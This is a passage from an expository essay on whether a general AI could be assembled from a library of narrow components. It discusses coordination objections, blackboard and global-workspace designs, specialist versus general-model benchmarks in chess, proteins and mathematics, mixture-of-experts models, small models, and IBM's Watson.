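Size is another problem, because a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once and so can't consider a whole library for every task. The system in *Selm* (2026) ranks skills by how useful they have been as well as how relevant they look, and selects which to update or keep. In *SkillSmith*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) hide skills at random to estimate how much each contributes, alone and in combination with others.

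Some results make it hard to tell how much such skills add. Zhang and Jia (2026) describe *EvoAgent*, an agent that reviews its finished sessions and proposes new skills, which the user has to approve. On 172 foreign-trade cases, GPT-5.2 scored about 28% higher with this system than without it. But plain GPT-5.2 received only the user's final question, while EvoAgent can also draw on tools, memory and earlier conversation, any of which could have produced the gain.

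### The reach of a library

Suppose a library has one component that adds 4 to a number and another that adds 6. Starting from 0, chains of these two can produce every even number from 4 upwards, but no odd numbers. With a third component that adds 10, the chains still produce no new numbers. If the third component adds 1 instead, they can produce every positive whole number. As with SATzilla's solvers, a new component is valuable for what the others can't do, which here means what they can't do even in combination. Likewise, the library can't handle the ship's log of task 1,001 unless some combination of its components can read the handwriting.

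Some libraries have no gaps of this kind in principle. Ellis and colleagues note that a general programming language can express a solution to any problem a computer can solve. The limit is the time it takes to find that solution. DreamCoder's original operations were enough to sort a list, but the system would never have found the program by brute force. It succeeded because it had already stored operations for simpler jobs, such as finding the largest number in a list. If a hard task has no easier ones leading up to it, a growing library has nothing useful to store, and every unrelated component makes the search longer.

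## Must the coordinating part already be general?

People chose DreamCoder's training tasks, and Voyager's tasks came from GPT-4, which was already a general model. A library that could take on any task would need a part of its own to decide what to do, and the most serious objection to the proposal is that this part would already have to be general.

Suppose a museum sends the library photographs of the ship's log from task 1,001 and asks what the weather was like on the voyage. The coordinator has five jobs:

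1. It has to understand the request, which means working out that the answer lies in the log's remarks about wind and sea.
2. It has to split the task into steps, such as reading the handwriting, finding the weather entries and converting old terms like "fresh gale" into wind speeds.
3. It has to choose a component for each step.
4. It has to notice when a step fails, for example when the cheque reader returns nonsense.
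5. If nothing in the library fits, it has to decide what to do instead. It could build a new component, ask a person or look for newspaper reports of the voyage.

A coordinator that could do all this for any task would need to know something about nearly everything people do, so it would already be general. The library would only make it more skilful, as a calculator does for an accountant. If the coordinator lacked that knowledge, the system would fail at tasks the coordinator didn't understand, however good the components were.

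The strength of the objection depends on what "any task" means. A travel website can combine flights, hotels and payments without understanding holidays because its programmers worked out the steps in advance. On the coverage reading of "general", engineers could in principle do the same for every task on the list, and the coordinator would only have to look up the right steps. The objection is much stronger on the learning reading, where nobody has worked out the steps.

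The objection also cannot prove that every general system needs a general part. If every general system needed one, the coordinator would need a general coordinator inside it, which would need another, and so on without end. At some level, a general system has to consist of parts that aren't general, as a brain consists of neurons. A coordinator could therefore be built from narrow parts too, but its builders would have to explain how those parts do the five jobs, and having more chess engines and translation programs would not help them explain it.

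### Voss and Goertzel

Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur who took part in the discussions that led to the name "AGI", thinks AGI can't be built from narrow systems. In *No, you can't get from Narrow AI to AGI*, an article for Towards Data Science, he argues that their designs and data representations differ too much for the systems to be combined, let alone support one another. The shared protocols described earlier address only part of this objection, because they let systems share results but not skills.

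Voss also argues that a narrow system can't adapt. Its builders fix much of its logic and prepare its data, so it usually lacks long-term memory, the ability to learn from a single example and any means of monitoring its own reasoning. He says developers can't just "bolt on" these abilities later. Voyager's store of programs is a partial counterexample, but it worked because GPT-4 could read and revise the programs, which a narrow system such as a cheque reader couldn't do.

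The third objection is about who does the adapting. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) treats generality as the ability to learn. He writes that when people select and format the data a program learns from, the additional intelligence "resides in the human, not the software". Likewise, when an engineer builds the component that the library lacks for task 1,001, the additional intelligence is the engineer's.

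Voss accepts that a general system gives up some performance on individual tasks. He thinks Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if its designers had also wanted it to learn language and direct air traffic. This trade-off is a good reason for a general system to use specialists. But his own design stores all knowledge and skills in one network, because he thinks engineers' usual preference for separate modules is the opposite of what AGI requires.

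Ben Goertzel makes a broader claim, which he named the "core AGI hypothesis" in 2014, the year he published his survey *Artificial General Intelligence*. The claim is that creating systems with broad scope and a strong ability to generalise is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating narrower ones. If he is right, engineers could keep improving narrow systems without getting closer to a general one. In *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), though, he recalls seeing why some researchers had begun to think of human-level AGI as a "grab bag of narrow tricks" that had been useful in human evolution.

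The hypothesis is a working assumption, and Goertzel (2023) says in *Generative AI vs. AGI* that AI researchers are far from agreeing on it. He supports it mainly by observing that people usually have to reprogram a narrow system after even a small change of context, while a person adjusts without help. This is true of individual narrow systems, but it doesn't settle whether narrow parts could together form a system of a different kind. Goertzel's own marketplace of AI services depends on the hope that they could.

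Goertzel's 2023 paper also classifies systems by what coordinates them. If a language model directs the other parts and talks to the user, he counts the whole as a language-model system, even when it includes a mathematics program such as Wolfram Alpha. He thought such systems would not reach human-level AGI with realistic amounts of computing power, though a language model might be one component of a system that did. His reason was that language models are narrow, although their scope is so wide that people mistake it for generality. He thought they could do the kinds of task that already appear on the Internet, but not invent new kinds.

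If Goertzel is right about that, a library run by a language model would be limited by what the model understands. Models have improved a lot since 2023 and now solve previously unsolved research problems. Goertzel could answer that solving a stated problem is still a familiar kind of task. But that would make his standard very demanding, since most people never invent a new kind of task either.

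### Managers, markets and firms

One reply to the objection is the earlier point that a manager need not be better than the experts it directs. This comparison shows that a coordinator can be mediocre at everything, but not that it can be narrow. The head of an engineering team who knew nothing about bridges, money or deadlines couldn't tell a finished design from a useless one.

Even so, the library has a larger role in this reply than in the objection. Some definitions of AGI, such as OpenAI's, require a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. A coordinator with a modest understanding of many subjects would not meet that standard alone, but it might with enough excellent specialists. The system would then need both the coordinator's generality and the library's level of performance.

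Another reply is that a market can do the coordinating without a central mind. The economist Friedrich Hayek used the example of tin in 1945. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without knowing why it is scarce or who needs it more. Yet in each firm, a person who understands the business has to work out how to manage with less tin.

Markets do not always need such clever participants. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder ran a simulated market in which programs made random bids and offers, subject only to a rule against trading at a loss. The programs still achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade, which is evidence that a market's rules can replace some of its participants' intelligence. But Gode and Sunder had given each program the value or cost of every unit it could trade. In a market of AI specialists, each component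 would have to estimate how well it could do a job, and the cheque reader has no reliable way to estimate how well it could read a ship's log.

Firms are a third example. An aircraft manufacturer can build an airliner that none of its employees could design alone, so an organisation can do more than any one of its members. To see what the organisation itself contributes, suppose the firm kept its departments, forms and procedures but replaced every employee with a program that did exactly what the job description said. Trade unions sometimes organise something similar, called a work-to-rule, in which employees follow the written rules and do nothing extra. Work slows down because the rules don't cover everything and firms rely on people to handle the exceptions.

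People also supply the missing understanding in some proposals for combining software. *What is AGI?* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013) describes a hypothetical "Kludge AI" assembled from narrow systems, superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. It also cites the "combination hypothesis" of Alfred Spector, then head of research at Google, that combined systems become intelligent when people continually give them feedback. Those people would notice the failures and decide what a better answer looked like, two of the hardest parts of the coordinator's work.

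### Blackboard systems

Computer scientists have also designed ways for programs to cooperate with very little central intelligence. In a blackboard system, specialist programs communicate through a shared store of partial results, called the blackboard, rather than calling one another. Each program monitors the blackboard and adds to it when it contains something the program can use.

The best-known example is Hearsay-II, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1970s to understand spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words. As Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues (1980), in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, explain, each specialist had a condition that said when it could contribute and an action that said what it would add. For the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", the work went roughly as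 follows:

1. One specialist divided the sound into short segments and labelled them.
2. Another grouped the segments into possible syllables.
3. A third looked up words containing those syllables, typically finding about 50 candidates at each position.
4. Others joined neighbouring words into phrases and checked their grammar.
5. For a promising phrase, one specialist predicted which words could come before or after it, and another compared those words with the sound.
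6. A final specialist stopped the search when it found a complete sentence with a high enough score, or when time or memory ran out.

Often many specialists could act at once, so a scheduler gave each possible action a priority and ran the one with the highest. It estimated priorities from factors such as how credible the existing guesses were and how much of the sentence they covered. This was arithmetic and didn't require the scheduler to interpret the sentence.

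In one experiment, the scheduling cut the share of sentences the system got wrong from 48% to 29% and more than halved the time it took. In its final form, Hearsay-II misinterpreted 9% of 23 new sentences. However, the scheduling helped only where the specialists could score their own guesses reliably. Word guesses from sound alone included only about 75% of the words spoken, and their scores were too unreliable to guide the search. Erman and colleagues therefore had the early stages run in a fixed order.

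HARPY, a rival system from the same university, did better with less separation between parts. Its builders compiled the grammar, pronunciations and rules for joining words into one network of 15,000 nodes. In comparable tests it misinterpreted 5% of sentences and used about a third as much computation. Erman and colleagues attribute its better results partly to more thorough testing and better knowledge of how words run together. They expected HARPY's design to work less well on tasks that needed more complicated kinds of knowledge.

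Hearsay-II shows that a system can choose its next step and combine partial answers without a central part that understands the subject. But its designers had already done the coordinator's first two jobs, because they knew every task would be a spoken question and had divided the work into sounds, syllables, words and phrases. Researchers later applied the design to protein crystals and images, but each subject needed its own specialists.

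Researchers have recently revived the blackboard for teams of language models. In *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025) describe a main agent that answers questions using a large collection of files. It posts a request, and helper agents, each responsible for some of the files, decide whether to respond. The main agent doesn't need to know what each helper can do, which removes much of the routing problem. But it still makes the plan, writes the requests and decides which responses to use. Every agent is a language model. In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), a language model also replaces the scheduler and chooses which agent acts next.

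Volunteering is harder for narrow specialists because they have to recognise tasks outside their field. Suppose each of 1,000 specialists wrongly volunteers for 1% of such tasks, independently of the others. Then a task that none of them can do will still attract ten volunteers on average. The chance that nobody volunteers is:

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

The system would therefore recognise only about one impossible task in 23,000 because no specialist offered to do it. To recognise 90% of them this way, it would need specialists that each made a wrong offer only about once in 10,000 tasks. Otherwise, another part of the system has to judge the offers, and that part needs to understand the task.

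### A workspace that specialists share

Global workspace theory offers a similar design. Bernard Baars proposed it in the 1980s as a theory of consciousness, and Carruthers used it to explain how a mind made of modules could think flexibly. In this theory, specialised processes work in parallel and compete for a small shared workspace, whose contents then go out to all of them. Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues built a version from neural networks in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2021).

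They use driving as an illustration. One specialist watches the car's position in its lane, another tunes the radio and a third responds to loud noises. After a thud under the wheels, the third should take priority. In their network, each specialist gets a score for how well its information matches what the workspace currently needs. The network converts the scores into shares of the workspace:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

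Here *s* is a specialist's score and *w* is its share. If the lane specialist scores 1, the radio specialist 0 and the noise specialist 4, their shares are about 5%, 2% and 94%. In a stricter version, only a fixed number of top scorers can write to the workspace. Every specialist then reads the result and updates its own state.

This also needs fewer links than having every specialist communicate directly with every other one. With 100 specialists, direct communication needs 9,900 one-way links. A workspace with five slots needs 1,000, because each specialist writes to and reads from each slot.

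The size of the workspace matters. Goyal and colleagues trained networks to predict the paths of bouncing balls and measured how well the specialists divided the balls among themselves, with 1 as a perfect score. The score was 0.28 without a workspace. It rose to 0.92 with five slots but was only 0.15 with two and 0.35 with ten. When the task was to track a hidden object in a video, the workspace raised accuracy only from 70.8% to 71.3%.

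The most relevant experiment tested transfer by having networks learn one Atari video game and then another, across 36 pairs of games. With a workspace, the median score was 13% higher on the first game and 11% higher on the second. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a better division of knowledge made it easier to reuse what the network had learned and harder to overwrite it.

No central part understands the task in this design. The whole network learns during training what deserves attention, and the scores come from that training. But the specialists also need compatible representations, which Goyal and colleagues give them by training them together. This answers Voss's objection about incompatible representations only for specialists trained in the same network. A finished chess engine and translation program could share a workspace only if an engineer, or more training, connected them.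 The result is closer to the single system Ngo expected, which learns its own parts, than to a library.

### Is coordination the missing part?

*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (Chang, 2026) reverses the objection. Edward Chang, a computer scientist at Stanford, argues that language models already contain the broad knowledge that AGI needs and mainly lack coordination. He compares a language model to an ocean full of fish, where the fisherman must still decide where to cast the net, which fish to keep and when to stop, however large the ocean is.

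His coordination layer has four levels. The first uses examples and instructions to bring out the relevant knowledge. The second checks whether the model's reasoning supports its answer. The third keeps a record of decisions and reasons, so that the system can undo a mistake. The fourth manages debates among several agents and decides when to give an answer, revise it or withhold it.

For the first level, Chang proposes a measure of how strongly the context favours a particular interpretation:

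$$S = \rho - d - \gamma \log k$$

- ρ is how strongly the examples call up the intended pattern.
- d is how unstable the result is when the wording changes slightly.
- k is the number of examples, and γ sets the cost of adding more.

The model uses either the interpretation in the prompt or the one it learned in training, whichever has the higher S. In one test, Chang gave models two examples, 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7, in which the minus sign means "add". When then given 8 − 3, every leading model he tested answered 11. The formula can describe such switches after they happen, but Chang accepts that it can't yet predict them.

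His evidence for the checking level comes from 100 mathematics problems with misleading hints. GPT-3.5 never adopted a false hint, while GPT-4o adopted 4.2% of them and GPT-5.1 adopted 11.4%. Chang attributes this to stronger models being better at inventing reasons to agree. He added a judge that compared the model's reasoning with its answer, without access to the correct answer, and made the model try again if they conflicted. GPT-5.1 then adopted no false hints and still accepted 88% of the valid ones.

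That is a useful improvement, but the numbers are hard to interpret. A single run of 100 problems can't produce a rate of 11.4%. Chang also gives 11.4% as the share of these failures in which the model reasoned its way to the right answer before adopting the hint. If so, a check for conflicts between reasoning and answer would catch only about one failure in nine, and something else must explain the fall to zero. The test also used familiar kinds of problems, so it measured reliability rather than generality.

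Chang makes a testable prediction. On a test of causal reasoning, leading models scored at least 96% for safety on questions about which things tend to occur together. On questions about what would have happened under different conditions, GPT-4-Turbo scored 75% and GPT-5.2 only 20%. He predicts that, without a separate coordination layer, no model will narrow this gap to within ten points through larger scale or more training in reasoning. The 20% score comes from 100 questions and a model that OpenAI has since replaced, so newer models would be a better test.

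Even if Chang is right, his argument offers little support for a library of narrow systems. He says coordination can't bring out patterns a model never learned. His layer works on top of a general model, and some of the layer's own work is general too. An ordinary program could record decisions or end a debate after ten rounds. But the judge has to decide whether the evidence supports a conclusion, and the argument might be about medicine, contract law or historical weather records.

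## Where do specialised systems still beat general models?

A general coordinator needs a library of specialists only if they do some jobs better, faster or more cheaply than it could alone. General models have overtaken specialised systems in mathematics and finance, but specialists are still far ahead in chess.

### From pipelines to single networks

For decades, speech recognition used a chain of components. A typical system after Hearsay-II had an acoustic model that turned a recording into likely speech sounds, a pronunciation dictionary that matched the sounds to words, and a language model that gave higher scores to plausible sequences of words. During the 2010s, researchers replaced the chain with single neural networks trained on recordings paired with transcripts.

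Translation changed in the same way. Google's older system looked up each phrase of a sentence in a table, then used separate models to order the results and score their fluency. In 2016 Google began to replace it with a single network and said the change cut errors by an average of 60%. Google's researchers then trained a network to translate between Japanese and English and between Korean and English, and found that it could also translate Japanese into Korean, although it hadn't been trained on that pair. A library could do this by chaining two components through English, but it would lose distinctions that English doesn't mark, such as the levels of politeness in Japanese and Korean.

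In a pipeline, each module passes on its best guesses and discards the rest of its evidence. Developers also tune each module to its own target, which may not be what the next module needs. Training a single network avoids these problems by adjusting every part to reduce errors in the final result, but it requires many examples of the whole task from start to finish. Google had vast numbers of translated sentences to train on, whereas nobody has a million museum questions about a ship's log paired with correct answers. Chains of components may therefore still be the best option for unusual tasks.

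### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of such cases that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argued that AI researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually a method that relies on search or learning overtakes theirs by using much more computation. He thought researchers keep making this mistake because they plan for the computers they have, while the price of computation keeps falling.

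His examples include Deep Blue, which won at chess by searching enormous numbers of positions. Its win disappointed researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, statistical methods beat programs that contained expert knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. People still design each network, and they build knowledge into the training data when they choose and label it. Networks that recognise objects in photographs work well partly because their designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. Brooks wanted researchers to count a method's total cost, including this human work and the electricity.

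Brooks was right that the human work hadn't disappeared. He also thought the cost of computation made the approach unsustainable, but that prediction has held up badly. Developers have spent far more on computation since 2019, and their models have kept improving.

Sutton's lesson is an argument against writing human knowledge into programs by hand. It doesn't rule out specialists, since several of the winning programs he describes could play only one game. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, accept the lesson and still favour specialisation. They expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a program that predicts protein shapes, but they think the program will still benefit from working only on proteins. The lesson therefore counts against Cyc and hand-designed pipelines, but it doesn't settle whether a system that learns one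 subject will lose to a system that learns many.

### Mathematics and finance

In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry, while AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People first translated the problems into formal language. The systems solved four of the six problems, one point short of a gold medal, and took up to three days on some of them.

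A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems in the new contest, enough for gold. They read the questions and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. Google's was a general model with some specialisation, since it had received extra training in mathematical reasoning.

By September 2026, a general model had scored 98% on one of the hardest mathematics tests, the research-level problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The same model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the grid puzzles on which no deep-learning entry had passed 1% in 2020. OpenAI also sells it for programming and office work.

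*BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a language model for finance with 50.6 billion parameters. The financial data company Bloomberg trained it on 569 billion tokens, or pieces of words, from financial documents and general text. Bloomberg tested it on five public financial tasks and twelve of its own, such as picking out names and judging whether news was positive. The model did much better on these tasks than earlier models of comparable size.

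OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) tested both models on financial text, although neither was built for finance. GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on most of the tasks they had in common, including questions that required arithmetic on company reports. Smaller models trained for a single task still did better at some jobs, such as picking out names.

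BloombergGPT may therefore never have led the field. It was only partly a specialist, since it had also learned from general text, and GPT-4 almost certainly had far more training. The comparison suggests that training on financial documents didn't make up for a large difference in scale. All these tasks involved reading about markets, which is a different skill from trading.

### Chess, proteins and storms

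Chess gives the clearest measurement of a specialist's lead. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had each model play 32 games against engines of varying strength, and placed the results on the rating scale of the chess website Lichess. The specialist, a network from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, was rated 2987, a figure that also appears in Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026).

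| Player | Kind | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Leela network | Specialist | 2987 |
| Median grandmaster | Person | 2730 |
| Queen | Language model joined to the Leela network | 2697 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | General model | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | General model | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | General model | 1822 |

A difference in ratings translates into an expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half:

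$$\text{expected score of A} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

At chess, Gemini, rated 2201, would score about one point in 90 games against the Leela network, rated 2987. The Leela network has only 240 million parameters and chooses its moves without searching ahead. A full chess engine, which also searches, is stronger still.

General models have improved quickly, however. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), OpenAI's o3 was the only model to play better than the average chess.com user, rated 611. Ratings from different websites aren't directly comparable, but the newer models are clearly much stronger. The 2026 test left out GPT-6 Astra, so the gap may already be smaller.

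Queen belongs to neither side of the comparison because it combines a small general language model with the specialised Leela network. Bhaskar and colleagues connected the language model to Leela's internal layers so that Queen could explain its moves. When they removed Leela from an early version and described the board in words instead, the rating fell from 1782 to 514 and the model lost all its games. Likewise, when a general model calls a chess engine or a proof checker, its score measures what the combination can do.

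A student who wants the best chess move should ask the specialist, but one who wants to know why it is best may still learn more from a general model. Leela can't explain its moves at all. Queen can, but when GPT-5.6-Sol graded the explanations on a five-point scale for their use of chess concepts, it gave Queen 2.76 and itself 3.61. A model is not an ideal judge of its own work, but Bhaskar and colleagues also accept that Queen is weak here and sometimes describes patterns that aren't on the board.

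Goldfeder and colleagues use protein structure prediction as their main example of a specialised system's success. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a 2020 contest in which entrants predicted shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its median accuracy score was 92.4 out of 100, far above the other entrants' scores. They were all protein programs too, so the contest can't show how far ahead of a general model AlphaFold was.

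Specialised systems in this field have since become broader. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It did better at several of these tasks than programs built for just one of them, though all the tasks were still in molecular biology.

Specialised systems also lead in hurricane forecasting. A model that Google DeepMind trained to forecast hurricanes has done well against earlier forecasting models, though those were also specialised for weather. A language model could explain such a forecast to a mayor deciding whether to evacuate a town, but it would first have to be given the forecast.

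### Why some leads last

Much of the pattern is explained by how well learning from general text transfers to a task. To answer a question about a company's accounts, a model has to read English, do arithmetic and know what a company is, and general text teaches all three. But very little in novels, contracts or news reports helps a model predict how a protein will fold.

The specialised systems that still lead also learned from large amounts of data that ordinary text doesn't contain. Leela learned from games it played against itself, each with a definite result. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 known protein structures, and weather models learned from decades of measurements from around the world.

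Specialised systems keep this advantage only until someone gives a general model similar training. Mathematics was a good candidate for such training because a computer can check many answers automatically, and a model that reasons better is useful for many other tasks. Developers have less reason to spend heavily on teaching a language model chess, since excellent chess engines are free.

Hard-coded rules also help specialised systems. A chess engine chooses only from the legal moves its code generates, so it can't move a bishop through a pawn. General models still occasionally attempt illegal moves because they have to track the board themselves.

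The remaining reasons are speed and cost. The Leela network evaluates a position in a single pass, while a general model may write pages of reasoning before it moves. Even when a specialist is no more accurate, it can be the better choice for a job that has to finish in a few milliseconds or that a company repeats a billion times.

### Do AI systems have a general factor?

If skills transfer within general models, a model that is good at one thing should tend to be good at others. Researchers have tested this with the statistical methods that psychologists use to measure *g* in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the differences among 156 language models on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 versions of recent models on twelve benchmarks and found that every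 pair of benchmarks was positively correlated and that the leading component accounted for 79.4% of the variation.

Both figures are well above the 40 to 60% that *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives for people. One reason is that the models come from different generations, and newer ones do better at almost everything. A study of people aged 4 to 40 would produce a large general factor in the same way. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the leading factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to about 60%.

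Krakauer also reports that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, the factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. Krakauer acknowledges that the later figure comes from just four models. With so few models, even unrelated scores would typically produce a leading component that accounts for about 60% of the variation, so the 64% is weak evidence for any general factor in that group, and the fall could be partly chance.

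A single number also misses some differences between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) cites an analysis that found a second component, which distinguishes models that are good at programming but weaker at vision and mathematics. That profile was common in Anthropic's Claude models. Zhu found that three factors predicted a model's score on a withheld benchmark slightly better than one did, though only with some prediction methods.

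All these samples contain only language models. The correlations would be weaker if the samples included Leela and AlphaFold, which excel in their own fields but would score zero on almost every benchmark. The general factor therefore describes how general models differ from one another. It isn't evidence that excelling in one field requires ability in the others, and chess engines excel at chess without broad ability.

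### A library inside one model?

Many large language models use a design called a mixture of experts, which sounds like a library inside a single network. A language model processes text one token at a time through a series of layers. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router that chooses among them for each token:

$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

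- x is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches the layer.
- E is an expert, which turns that list into a new one.
- g is the weight that the router gives to the expert's result.
- k is the number of experts that the router chooses.
- y is the combined result, which goes on to the next part of the network.

Mixtral, a model the company Mistral released in 2023, has 32 layers with eight experts each, and a router in each layer sends each token to two of them. The model has 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for each token. This design lets a model store more without a matching increase in the computation needed to run it.

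The experts in a mixture-of-experts model often don't specialise in subjects as human experts do. Albert Jiang and colleagues, who built Mixtral, looked for experts in particular subjects and found that papers on biology and philosophy used nearly the same ones. The patterns they did find had more to do with the form of the text. For example, the model often sent the spaces that indent computer code to the same experts. In an earlier model, Barret Zoph and colleagues found experts that mostly handled punctuation, verbs or proper names, but none that specialised in one language. In other models, the division can be closer to subject matter. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that some experts in their model OLMoE dealt largely with scientific papers or computer code.

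In a mixture-of-experts model such as Mixtral, even an expert that handles mostly computer code can't write a program alone. It performs one step in one layer, and processing a 20-token sentence takes 640 separate routing decisions. The experts also train together and share the rest of the network, whereas a chess engine taken out of a library of narrow systems still works.

Goldfeder and colleagues see the use of this design as an admission that one set of parameters can't serve every task equally well. The design is some evidence for that, and it avoids part of the compromise that Liao and colleagues think a single model must make. But the way it divides the work emerges during training and rarely matches the jobs people would give to separate programs, so it offers little support for assembling a general system from specialist systems that have already been trained.

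### The case for small specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues argue more broadly that resources are always limited, so a system that spreads its capacity over many tasks has less for each. Training on one task can also make a system worse at another, which researchers call negative transfer. They compare this to evolution, in which an organism that can survive in many environments is seldom the best suited to any one. They conclude that predicting protein structures and folding laundry should be left to separate AI systems.

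This argument is persuasive for tasks as different as those two. Mathematics is a harder case, because the general models that overtook AlphaProof also had to write poems and computer programs. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a general system could match a specialist if it developed specialised parts internally. That is reasonable, but it makes their claim hard to test, because they could explain any general model's success this way. For important work such as medicine, they recommend building the best available specialists and combining them where necessary. Engineers would design the coordination, and the result would be a composable library.

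A more practical argument for specialised models is that they cost less to run. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA observe that AI agents mostly use language models for narrow, repetitive jobs, such as extracting a date from an email or filling in a form for another program. They argue that a small model can learn to do such a job reliably, and that running a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion. Developers can retrain the small model with a few hours of computing, for example to make it always answer in the format the next program expects.

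Some small models were already very capable. Belcak and colleagues cite one with 8 billion parameters that did better than GPT-4o at calling tools. They recommend keeping large models for open-ended conversation and difficult reasoning. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) similarly recommends small models as the default and large ones as a fallback.

The possible savings are large. Suppose a call to a large model costs one cent and a call to a small one a twentieth of that. An agent that makes 100 calls to the large model costs $1 to run. Sending 90 of those calls to small models instead reduces the total to 14.5 cents. If 5% of the small-model calls fail and the large model has to repeat them, the total rises to 19 cents, assuming the system detects the failures.

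Belcak and colleagues take seriously the objection that large models may still be cheaper in practice, because a company can keep one busy with every kind of request. In the same example, a small model working at full capacity costs a twentieth as much per call as a busy large one. If the small model is idle 95% of the time and the company still pays for its machine, that advantage disappears. A library with thousands of rarely used specialists would have this problem unless many of them shared machines.

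Another objection is that larger models understand language better, which might help even with a narrow task. Belcak and colleagues reply that extra training can make up the difference, and that agents usually break a complex problem into steps too simple to need much understanding. The second reply assumes that the coordinator has already divided the problem well.

Their method for replacing a large model works as follows:

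1. Record the calls that an agent makes to the large model, along with the answers.
2. Remove private information from the records.
3. Group similar calls together to find the jobs that recur.
4. Choose a small model for each job and train it on the relevant records, typically 10,000 to 100,000 examples.
5. Repeat the process as the agent's work changes.

This is a workable design for a growing library, but the general model must do each job thousands of times before a specialist can learn from the records. The general model also continues to handle jobs too rare to justify a specialist, such as reading a single ship's log.

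## How well do teams of AI agents work in practice?

Good specialists are useful to a library only if they can work together. In 2011, a large number of them did so in IBM's Watson, which beat two of the most successful contestants on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, finishing with $77,147 to their $24,000 and $21,600.

### Watson and HuggingGPT

Watson had no single method of answering questions. David Ferrucci's team at IBM combined more than 100 techniques, most of them narrow programs for analysing text, which worked on each clue in stages:

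1. Several programs analysed the clue and worked out what kind of answer it needed, such as a city or a date.
2. Search programs looked through a large store of reference works, news and other text for possible answers, often finding a few hundred.
3. A quick filter kept about 100 of them.
4. More than 50 scoring programs rated each remaining candidate, each using one kind of evidence. For example, one checked whether the dates fitted and another whether the answer was of the right type.
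5. A statistical model combined the scores into a level of confidence, and Watson pressed its buzzer only if the best candidate's confidence was high enough.

In simplified form, the last step works like this:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_i w_i s_i)}}$$

Here *s* is the rating from one scoring program, *w* is that rating's weight, *b* is a constant and *p* is the confidence. IBM set the weights by training the model on thousands of old questions with known answers.

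Suppose *b* is −2, the rating for the right type of answer has a weight of 1, and the rating for matching passages of text has a weight of 3. A candidate of the right type (1) with a poor text match (0.2) gets a confidence of 0.40. A candidate of the wrong type (0) with a good text match (0.9) gets 0.67, so it ranks higher.

Watson's best-known mistake had a similar cause. Under the heading "U.S. Cities", the clue described a city whose two largest airports are named after a hero and a battle of the Second World War. The answer was Chicago, but Watson wrote "Toronto". It had learned from earlier questions that headings were a weak guide to the type of answer. Its confidence was only about 14%, but the rules of the final round required it to answer.

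Watson is probably the best example of narrow components producing an ability that none of them had alone. Its coordinator only had to follow a fixed order and add up weighted scores. But every task was a short clue with a short factual answer, so IBM's engineers could work out the steps in advance, as Hearsay-II's designers had done for speech. An early version also took two hours to answer one question on a single processor, and IBM used 2,880 cores to bring this down to a few seconds.

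IBM then tried to apply Watson to medicine. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas put its Watson project on hold in 2016 after spending $62 million, and IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022. One likely difficulty was that Watson's last step would have needed to train on thousands of questions about cancer treatment with agreed answers, and nobody had them.

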